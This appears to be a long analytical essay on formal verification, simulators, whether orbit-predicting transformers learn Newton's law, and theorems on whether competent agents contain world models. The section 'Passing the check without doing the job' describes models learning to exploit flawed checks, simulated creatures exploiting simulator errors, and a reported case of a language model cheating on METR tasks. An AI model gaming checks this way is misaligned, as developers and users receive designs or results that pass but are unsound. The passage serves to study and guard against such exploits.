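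Suppose oil on the floor limits the cart's braking to 0.6 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second and with the longest delay, the cart now needs 0.3 + 1.88 = 2.18 metres to stop, but it has only 2 metres. It hits the wall even though the proof contains no mistake.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson directed this criticism at guaranteed safe AI. He argued that researchers lack precise enough models of systems as complicated as the human body, as well as the measurements those models need, and that AI is unlikely to supply them soon.

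Supporters can reply that the guarantee was only ever meant to hold relative to a world model, and that a cautious model can allow for some of what its builders don't know. For the cart, they could lower the weakest braking in the model to 0.5, which covers the oil. The fastest plan that the verifier accepts would then drop from about 1.8 to 1.1 metres per second. In a system with hundreds of uncertain quantities, this sort of caution could rule out every useful plan.

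Ammann's plan also includes monitoring while the system runs, to check whether observations still match the model. If the cart tapped its brakes well before the braking point and measured 0.6, it could slow to 1.2 metres per second and stop in time. If it noticed the oil only after it began braking at the braking point, it would be too late to stop in time.

These replies are convincing for quantities that the model contains but gets somewhat wrong, and less so for things it leaves out, such as a forklift parked in front of the wall. A wider range for the braking wouldn't help with the forklift, and a monitor would help only if its sensors detected it. For physical systems, then, a proof is strongest where people also control the surroundings, for instance by fencing off the cart's lane.

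Simulators have a similar limit. The one in Zephyrus divides the atmosphere into cells about 3.5 degrees across, or almost 400 kilometres at the equator, with eight vertical layers. It simulates five days of weather in about 25 seconds on one graphics processor. This resolution can be enough for questions about broad weather patterns, but a thunderstorm fits inside a single cell, so the simulator can't test a claim about the gusts at one building site. A surrogate model has a further limit, since it is reliable only near its training cases.

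### Passing the check without doing the job

A weakness in the check matters more once training rewards a model for passing it. Suppose a developer rewards a model for designing light brackets that satisfy the stress formula. The formula has no term for holes, so every hole saves weight without affecting the calculated stress. The formula still gives 125 megapascals for a 17 mm plate with a 30 mm hole next to the wall. But only 20 mm of the plate's width is left there, so the actual stress is over 310 megapascals, well above the yield limit. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can learn to produce such designs without intending to deceive anyone.

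This changes how well the filter works. In the earlier example, 240 out of 1,000 proposals passed, and 200 of those were sound. Suppose that after training 900 pass, but only 300 of them are sound, because adding holes is easier than finding a good shape. The pass rate has risen from 24% to 90%, so a developer who watches only that figure would think training had gone very well, but the share of passing designs that are sound has fallen from 83% to 33%.

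Simulators also have exploitable flaws. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples from programs that evolve designs by trial and selection. In one, simulated creatures were supposed to evolve to swim. The simulator moved them in time steps that were accurate for ordinary motion but built up errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. A model of atomic forces that creates energy could be exploited in the same way if a developer used it as the check.

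Current language models also exploit checks. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, reported in June 2026 that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Dalrymple argues that a program that checks proofs is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. Code can pass ten tests by storing the ten answers, but a proof requirement rules that out. A gap in the specification can still be exploited. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it for every input. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Ammann accepts that as proof becomes automatic, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions,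 and part of the programme aims to help people audit them.

In the workshop, the most direct audit is to load some of the accepted brackets. The workshop should pick them at random and keep the results out of the reward, or training may exploit this test as well. If all 20 tested brackets hold, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 brackets with no failures.

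## Whether accurate prediction recovers physical law

Suppose a model has correctly predicted, for every bracket the workshop has tested, whether it would hold. The model may have learned the stress formula, or it may have learned a summary of past brackets that happens to give the same answers. Astronomy has a famous example of this difference. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be next month. Several decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

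F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's formula also applies to falling apples and to tides, about which Kepler's ellipses imply nothing. A network that predicts orbits well could have learned something like either one.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They turned positions into tokens by sorting each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

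On solar systems outside the training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a group of bodies consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines their next positions. Vafa and his co-authors reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on this state when it learns a new task from a few examples.

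### How the inductive bias probe works

Their inductive bias probe tests which rules a model tends to learn. The researchers fine-tune the model on a small dataset whose labels depend only on the true state, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many other datasets, starting from the original model each time.

In one of their simpler test cases, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of up to five positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The state is the walker's current position. To make a dataset, the researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random and give every sequence of moves the label of the position where it ends.

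The table shows invented predictions for four sequences after fine-tuning on each of four such datasets. One learner tracks the position, and the other uses the last move.

| Moves | Position | Learner that tracks position | Learner that goes by last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, left | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| stay, stay | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| stay, right | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
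| right, stay | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The learner that tracks position always gives "right, left" and "stay, stay" the same label, because both end at position 1. Its labels for positions 1 and 2 agree in two of the four datasets, as expected of random labels. The learner that uses the last move always gives "stay, stay" and "right, stay" the same label, although they end at different positions. It gives "right, left" and "stay, stay" the same label only half the time.

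The probe turns this into two scores:

- respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both scores are necessary, because a model that labels every input 0 respects state perfectly but can't distinguish one state from another. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

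The state of an orbit consists of continuous numbers, so two orbits almost never have exactly the same state. The researchers therefore made 100 datasets of 100 examples and labelled each with a simple function of the state. The transformer extrapolated very differently from a learner that had direct access to the state. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

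### The forces it predicted

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict force. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points for the planets in our solar system, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. A very simple method did well with the same labels. It averaged the forces at the two labelled points whose states were most similar to the state at the point being predicted. So the labels contained enough information for a learner that used the right state.

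For a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance and varies by less than a factor of two. The true force on a planet falls by a factor of almost 20,000 between 0.3 and 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, the range of orbit sizes in the simulations. When they applied symbolic regression to the simple averaging method's predictions instead, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

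All five formulas were fitted to samples from the same fine-tuned model. Perhaps no short formula describes the model's predictions, and the search returned whatever happened to fit each sample. That explanation is simpler than the one in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a newsletter commentary on the experiment, which took the formulas to mean that the model encodes different laws for different samples. Under either explanation, the model didn't extrapolate by Newton's law.

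A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit when the star is much heavier, so the task may have been unfair. Vafa and his co-authors therefore trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and gave it two labelled points from each test orbit. It still did poorly on the probe, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

### Boards with the same legal moves

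The same probe gives less favorable results for networks trained on Othello than earlier work, which decoded the board from their activations. Vafa and his co-authors trained five kinds of network on 20 million games. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, their boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

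This suggested that the networks might group boards by their legal moves, since training to predict the next move doesn't reward finer distinctions. To test this, the researchers split the score for distinguishing states by whether the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 on different boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves. The other networks showed the same pattern, both in Othello and on the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move.

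A network that predicts legal moves on the line must represent the exact position at some stage of its computation, because it has to count the moves in some way to detect when the walker has reached the end. This is true even if the position has little influence on how the network extrapolates. Transformers did worse on the line than the other networks, all of which carry a running memory from step to step. That memory has to distinguish position 2 from position 3, because later moves depend on it, whereas a transformer can recount the moves from the whole sequence every time. This may explain the difference, though the researchers didn't test it.

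The Othello transformer still learned something useful about the board. After the same fine-tuning, it could tell which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first been trained on games. Yet its probe scores were no better than the untrained transformer's. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on new tasks like this one. However, they compared only five networks, and the one that best distinguished different boards had the lowest accuracy on all three tasks.

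### What a shorter memory changed

Lemos and co-authors showed in 2023 that a network could recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits if his laws of motion were built into it. In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for weaker assumptions that would also work, and made three changes to the transformer's training.

Liu and his co-authors first dropped the bins. In the original model, every bin began as a random list of numbers, so nothing indicated that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the trained model that Vafa's group had released, they could read the coordinates from the bins with an R² of only 0.86. On the resulting map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A network with a map this inaccurate can hardly compute a force that depends on distance. In small experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins made the map's error (1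 − R²) about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data reduced it by a factor of about 2.2.

Plain numbers avoid this problem, but they let small errors build up, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. The simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which may be why the earlier study found that bins worked better.

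The network still didn't represent the orbit mainly in Newton's terms. When it could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe could read the size and orientation of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. The third change limited the network to the two latest positions, and the probe could then read the force better than the ellipse's size and orientation.

| What the researchers measured | Two positions | 100 positions |
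|---|---|---|
| R² for reading the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for reading the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the orbit | higher | lower |

A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. If Δt is the time between positions and GM is the strength of the sun's pull, then for short steps

next ≈ 2·present − previous − GM·(present / r³)·Δt².

In Liu's simulations, GM is 1 and the time step Δt is 0.2. Suppose a planet in a circular orbit around a sun at (0, 0) moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) in one step. If it continued in a straight line, it would next reach (1.02, 0.20), but the sun's pull moves it 0.04 closer, to (0.98, 0.20). A network given only two positions has to compute this correction to predict well, and the correction is proportional to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue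 along it.

The ellipse also gives better predictions. If each of the two positions is off by about 0.01, the straight-line estimate is off by about 0.022, more than half the size of the correction for the sun's pull. Fitting a curve through 100 positions averages out most of these errors. So in this experiment, a developer who chose the model with the lowest prediction error would get the one whose activations encode Newton's force less precisely.

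Kepler's description is correct for these orbits, but it becomes a problem when something changes the orbit, such as a spacecraft firing its engine. Many of the 100 positions then belong to the old ellipse and distort the network's predictions. A method based on force needs only two positions recorded after the engine stops. Liu and colleagues expect a model that has learned the force to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

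Their task was also easier than Vafa's because the sun had the same mass in every simulation. In Vafa's main dataset, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. Around a star twice as heavy, the planet in the example would move to about (0.94, 0.20) instead of (0.98, 0.20), even though its last two positions were the same. A third position would be enough to determine the strength of the pull. Limiting the network to two positions therefore works here only because the sun's mass was fixed, so it can't be a general method for learning gravity.

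### Reading a force and using it

For the 2025 result, Vafa's group measured how the transformer extrapolated after fine-tuning. They didn't look for the force inside the network, though Liu and his co-authors describe the result as a failure of its internal representations. Liu's group measured what a linear probe could read from the activations, which is a different test, and a network could pass either one and fail the other.

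A network could encode the force and still extrapolate badly, because fine-tuning can teach it to use any other quantity that fits the few available labels. On an orbit where the distance r varies between 1 and 1.01, for example, 1/r² and the straight line 3 − 2r differ by at most about 0.0003. At r = 2, though, 1/r² is 0.25 and the straight line gives −1, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away. A network that encodes both quantities could learn either rule from such an orbit.

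A probe could also read the force from a network that doesn't use it. The editing experiment on Othello-GPT showed that the network uses its representation of the board, but Liu and his co-authors report no such experiment for orbits. The force is also easy to find in their set-up. With the sun's mass fixed, it depends only on the planet's present position, which the network receives as input. It is also roughly proportional to the difference between the predicted next position and the straight-line estimate. A probe might therefore find the force in any network that predicts well from two positions and keeps both positions readable. An R² of 0.999 shows that the force can be read very precisely from the activations, but not that the network would apply an inverse-square law to a new problem.

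The obvious next step is to fine-tune the two-position model on forces, as Vafa's group did with their own model. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on other variants of the orbit transformer in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained networks of about the original size on 100,000 orbits, divided into bins as before, and then fine-tuned them on only 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force.

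With ordinary next-token training, the average was 0.337, or an angle of about 70 degrees. The best variant scored 0.544, or about 57 degrees. It predicted the planet's motion relative to its star and was also trained to predict how its own encoding of each body would change. This is progress, but direction is the easier part of Newton's law, because the force always points straight at the star regardless of the masses. The comparison also used only one pretraining run of each model.

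The variant with an added module for the distances and relative motion between bodies predicted orbits best, but a different variant learned the force best. In the model that used relative motion, the additional objective reduced the average position error from 0.203 to 0.140 but increased drift in angular momentum, which a real planet conserves, from 0.45 to 0.73. When Christou and colleagues extended the comparison, the position error fell in only three of five runs.

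*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a more striking success with a joint-embedding model. Under Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to a^(−3/2), where a is the size of its orbit. When the researchers compared the frequencies in the model's encodings with the sizes of the simulated orbits, they found an exponent of −1.4991, although the model had received no physical labels.

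A physicist can derive Newton's inverse-square law from Kepler's law. On a circular orbit of radius a and frequency f, the acceleration is (2πf)²·a. Kepler's law makes f² proportional to a⁻³, so the acceleration is proportional to a⁻². But the physicist supplies the concept of acceleration and its connection to force. Any model that predicts these orbits accurately for long enough has to get their frequencies right, so this result confirms that the model learned a real regularity but doesn't show that it learned the force behind it.

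### What small orbit models can show about frontier systems

The transformer in the 2025 study refutes the general claim that a network that predicts accurately must have learned the underlying law, since one counterexample is enough, however small the network. It doesn't refute the narrower argument that predicting human text leads to such laws. Ellipses are sufficient for predicting undisturbed orbits, so this training didn't require the network to learn anything more. Text also covers rockets, tides and falling apples, so the compression argument still favours a single law of gravity there, and text contains explicit statements of the law.

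The Algorithmic Bridge raises the related objection that a model the size of the largest language models, with about 10,000 times as many parameters, might succeed where the small one failed. Vafa and his co-authors ran a small test on three large language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 times, along with an "outcome" for ten of those times, and asked it to fill in the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the outcomes were the strengths of the gravitational force.

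The published example is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. One of the known outcomes is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, at a squared distance of about 728. If the outcome follows an inverse-square law, multiplying it by the squared distance always gives the same number, here 0.0212. The squared distance at the last time is about 657, so the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' answers were still poor.

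All three models could have recited Newton's law if asked, but they mostly failed to recognise that it applied to an unlabelled column of numbers, which is a different failure from never having learned it. The test was also much smaller than the full probe and involved no fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have repeated it on the models of 2026, so it is weak evidence about what those can do.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha describes a harder test. He simulated 30 years of observations of the sun and a planet like Mars, as seen from a planet like Earth, and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. The model worked for 67 minutes, using plots and frequency analysis. It considered the sum of two circular motions, which amounts to a sun-centred system, but never got to ellipses. This was one informal trial, and Panchekha thinks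 he may have made it too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. It still shows that such a system can propose a geometry, test it against data and revise it, which the orbit transformer could not do.

The orbit studies are more directly relevant to models that learn from the measurements of a single field. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Peter Chang, one of Vafa's co-authors, says there has been a lot of hype about building such models for biology and physics, and Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". A model trained only on a workshop's load tests would be in much the same position as the orbit transformer. If all the brackets in those tests were steel, it could predict every held-out result without representing the yield limit as dependent on the material. Fine-tuning the model on a few aluminium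 brackets and then varying their thickness could reveal this, but testing it on more steel brackets wouldn't.

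## Whether competent action requires an internal world model

Unlike the orbit transformer, which only had to predict, a system that acts has to choose what to do. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove that no system can choose well without a model of its surroundings. Brooks's robots, which avoided chairs without a map, look like counterexamples. Whether they are depends on how the researchers define "choosing well" and "model", and their definitions differ a great deal.

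### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies a regulator that responds to the state S of a system with an action R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby called regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, measured by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Suppose a workshop is cold on half of all mornings and warm on the rest, and is comfortable only if the heater runs on cold mornings and stays off on warm ones. A controller that tosses a coin each morning makes the workshop comfortable half the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. A controller that follows the temperature makes it comfortable every morning, so the entropy is zero.

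Conant and Ashby proved that, in general, the simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state. If a regulator responds to the same state with actions that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring the more common one. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state, and the simplest one does so with a single action. Its actions are a function of the state, R = h(S), and Conant and Ashby called it a model only in this sense. They concluded that a brain must build models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

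The proof doesn't support such a strong claim. The function h can be constant, so if heating happens to be the best action in every state, a heater that is permanently on counts as a model of the workshop. Low entropy only means consistent outcomes, so a controller wired backwards that keeps the workshop consistently uncomfortable is also optimal. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the proof also gives the regulator perfect information about the state, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

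Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator has to store something worth calling a model. Information must arrive at two times, and the regulator must keep a summary of the first batch until it decides. It must decide optimally while storing as little as possible. The second batch must also be able to change the decision in enough ways that any difference in the regulator's beliefs could affect what it decides.

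Suppose an inspector examines two brackets in the morning, estimates a 3% chance of a crack in one and 20% in the other, and leaves a note for the evening crew. If the crew would accept any risk below 50%, the inspector can just approve both. But if the crew might later learn that a bracket is going above a doorway, where they accept at most 10%, the inspector has to distinguish the two in the note. If the limit could be anything, the inspector has to write down the probabilities themselves. Wentworth proved that, under his conditions, the stored summary (here, the note) corresponds exactly to the probability distribution over states given the first batch of information (here, the inspection).

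This is a real result about memory, but the note is a state representation, not a world model. It gives the chance that the bracket is cracked, but the crew still has to know how a cracked bracket behaves under load.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a similar claim, the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that keeps cancelling a certain class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate those disturbances. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known of these, for linear systems, in the mid-1970s.

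Suppose each kilowatt of heating keeps a workshop 5 degrees warmer than the air outside. If it is 10 degrees outside and the target is 20, the heater has to supply 2 kilowatts. A simple controller that supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree below the target leaves the workshop at 18.3 degrees, because it would supply no heat at the target temperature. Engineers solve this with integral control, which keeps raising the heat while the workshop is too cold and lowering it while the workshop is too warm. The heating settles only when the workshop is at the target, which takes 2 kilowatts, or 4 if the temperature outside drops to zero.

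The controller's internal model is the heating level it stores, θ. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) explains that once the error is gone, this level follows the equation dθ/dt = 0, which can generate any constant signal. The controller can therefore cancel a constant disturbance. If the outside temperature rises and falls in a daily sine wave, the controller will always lag behind. To cancel the wave completely, it needs an internal oscillator with the same period.

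Francis and Wonham's theorem requires the controller to work even when the system differs somewhat from the one it was designed for. Without this condition, an engineer could measure everything and leave the heater set at 2 kilowatts. But if the insulation gets damp and each kilowatt adds only 4 degrees, that setting leaves the workshop at 18 degrees. The integral controller would raise the heat to 2.5 kilowatts and bring the workshop back to 20.

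The controller does this without any description of the walls or the weather. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that it must, however, contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance. For the integral controller, this amounts to assuming that the disturbance stays constant.

Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this principle and the good regulator theorem both define "internal model" so loosely that neither is evidence that an agent needs one. This seems right for agents that plan. An integrator can satisfy the principle, but it can't compare two courses of action or predict what would happen if somebody opened a door. The principle is still useful to control engineers because it identifies what they have to build into a controller.

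### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

A newer theorem uses the stronger sense of "world model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it as an approximation of the transition function, P(s' | s, a), which for the bracket was the table of loads and outcomes. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions.
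- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

A bent bracket never becomes sound again, which violates the second assumption. To satisfy it, the workshop would have to add an action such as "replace the bracket".

Competence means achieving goals that somebody else sets. A goal can be to reach a state now, at the next step or eventually, or to do several of these in sequence or as alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible. If the best possible plan for a repair succeeds 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth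 n.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either repair a machine itself or look for an engineer. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so a competent robot's choice reveals something about those probabilities. Their proof gives a method for estimating the probabilities from such choices.

Suppose a worn machine starts on 30% of attempts, and an observer wants to estimate this number from a robot's choices alone. The observer asks the robot to light either a green or a red lamp and then try the machine ten times. If the robot lights the green lamp, it succeeds when the machine starts at most r times. If it lights the red lamp, it succeeds when the machine starts more than r times. With r = 2, green succeeds only 38% of the time, so a perfectly competent robot chooses red. With r = 3, green succeeds 65% of the time, so the robot switches to green.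 The observer can infer from this switch that the machine's probability of starting is between about 0.26 and 0.36.

Each attempt involves two sub-goals, trying the machine and getting the required result, and the lamp adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. More attempts give a finer measurement, while a higher failure rate blurs the point at which the agent switches. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ satisfies

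|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For goals of depth 101, which is 50 attempts, and a failure rate of 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.075 if the true probability is 0.5. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound is 0.0047. This is nearly five times the event's own probability, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible. Goals would need a depth of about 8,900 to bring the bound below half the event's probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may not need to learn rare transitions. In engineering, these include many of the failures that people most want to prevent.

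They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formal guarantee didn't apply. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound does. The theorem's condition was therefore stricter than necessary, at least in this small environment.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a world model. For example, a robot that has to start a machine in its next step by pressing one of two buttons only needs to know which button is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the buttons work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues proved that for such agents no method can narrow down any transition probability.

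### Random choices and missing observations

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and for agents that don't see the full state.

Cifuentes also showed that simpler choices are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The observer can ask the robot to pick between one start and a run of failures. If the probability of a start is 30%, one start is more likely than four failures in a row (0.24) but less likely than three (0.34). An optimal robot's choices in these two cases place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

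Cifuentes points out that the extension to missing observations covers even an agent whose sensors show the same thing in every state. The goals have no deadline, so this agent can move at random until it happens to have tried the machine ten times, and its only real decision is which lamp to light. It can achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also thinks a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Most engineering jobs have deadlines, so this is a considerable restriction.

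### Imperfect agents and single transitions

Richens and colleagues show that longer goals can make up for a high failure rate in their bound on the error of an agent's world model. If an agent's failure rate stays within δ = 0.9 for goals up to depth 901, the error bound is 0.075 for a transition probability of P = 0.5. They conclude that even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals.

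But an agent's failure rate tends to rise with the length of the goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent chooses without randomness and considers only the goal and the present state, no fixed limit below 100% on its failure rate can hold for goals of every length. Suppose such an agent reaches 95% of the best possible success rate on some job. If it has to do the job 14 times, returning to the start in between, it reaches at most 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, of the best possible rate. This limit approaches zero as the number of repetitions grows. The proof doesn't cover agents with a memory, because they might improve as they go along.

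This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which is about goals up to a fixed depth. But it means an observer can't keep getting a more accurate model out of one such agent by setting longer goals and assuming the same δ.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. The observer offers a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, the estimate satisfies

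|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

Here n counts attempts, so the goals have depth 2n + 1. With 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| True probability | Bound of Richens and colleagues | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.0124 |

The newer bound is tighter for common events but looser for rare ones, because its first term doesn't shrink with the probability. It is also looser for very long goals, beyond a depth of about 500 in the top row, because its second term doesn't shrink with n. Lu and colleagues report a larger advantage for the newer bound, 0.67% against 5.31% at n = 100, but they appear to have put the same n into both formulas, although n counts attempts in one and sub-goals in the other. This would overstate the older bound by a factor of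 about 1.4.

The paper's Algorithm 1 takes a transition's true probability as an input. It works out a range from the agent's choices and certifies the transition if the true probability lies inside that range. Someone must therefore already know the true probability, from a simulator, records or tests. The algorithm can show where an agent's choices fit the true probabilities, but it can't find those probabilities. It also checks only the agent's first action for each pair of goals, so a robot that lit the right lamp and then abandoned the task would pass.

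Lu and colleagues acknowledge the need for an outside reference. They proved that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, somebody can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who assumed the robot was competent could end up with that false model.

They also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification. These agents planned routes on an explicit model that the researchers had built from limited experience. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find the good parts of such a model, but it isn't evidence that agents without an explicit model develop one.

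### When the environment changes

All of these results assume that the environment stays the same while the goals vary. Richens and colleagues report that Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. They add that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

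In one of the two machines with fans, heat turns on the fan, and in the other the fan draws in hot air. If a robot records heat and fan together at every step, and its actions lead to the same next readings with the same probabilities on both machines, it can plan equally well for either machine without knowing which one it has. But if an electrician wires the fan permanently on, only the second machine fails more often. To revise its plans without collecting new data, the robot has to know whether the heat causes the fan to run or the fan causes the heat.

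### Tools, general agents and simulators

None of these theorems requires a narrow tool to have a world model. A program that proposes a thickness for a standard bracket has one immediate goal, like the robot with two buttons. It only needs to rank the options correctly, which it can do without representing how likely any of them is to fail. The heating controller runs for years on a single stored number. The workshop should expect trouble when it gives such a tool a new kind of job, such as choosing a sequence of repairs, because the tool's past success doesn't show that it can predict what each repair will do.

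The 2025 theorem has more force for general agents. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to agents that can handle many long tasks, and this follows from their assumptions. Developers still don't have to build an explicit world model, since an agent trained only to achieve goals may acquire the information during training. The proof also doesn't depend on whether the information came from text, cameras or a robot arm, so the theorem doesn't settle the dispute between LeCun and the supporters of text and scale.

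The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has learned a physical law. The observer recovers a table of probabilities for the states and actions that the goals mention, and this table can't predict what happens under a load it doesn't list. Real brackets also wear out, which violates the assumption that probabilities never change, and they have cracks that cameras can't detect.

Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans, which would supply one component of guaranteed safe AI. However, a safety check needs to get rare failures right, and the extracted model is least reliable for these failures relative to how often they happen.

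When a language model can call a simulator, the theorem applies to the two together. It treats the agent as whatever turns a history and a goal into an action, which includes a simulator consulted before acting. The simulator's equations can then contain all the information about brackets, and the language model only has to set up the problem and read the result. The combined system can't be much more competent than its information allows, so an error in the simulator's yield limit restricts how competent it can be.

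Similarly, an agent that can try things out, as Brooks wanted, still needs information about the machine, but it can get that information through trials. It can arrive knowing nothing about the machine, press the button 50 times and count the starts. The theorem doesn't apply to the agent before these trials, because it can't yet choose the right lamp. Once it can, its record of the trials contains the probability that the observer would recover.

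### Whether recoverable information is a model

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. In the lamp example, suppose a programmer measures the machine and writes the robot a list: red lamp for r = 0, 1 or 2, green lamp for 3 and above. The observer recovers the same range as before, 0.26 to 0.36, even though nothing in the robot predicts whether the machine will start.

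Similarly, anyone who knows that each kilowatt adds 5 degrees can work out the outside temperature from the heater controller's stored heating level, although the controller only responds to that temperature. *The Algorithmic Regulator* would count this kind of dependence as a model, because it defines a regulator as containing a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world, K(W | R) < K(W).

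Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They hold that the observer imposes this model on the system. The model may also be trivial, which is how they explain robots like Brooks's that seem to manage without one. Competent action does require a model under such a broad definition, but the claim no longer helps predict what the system will do next.

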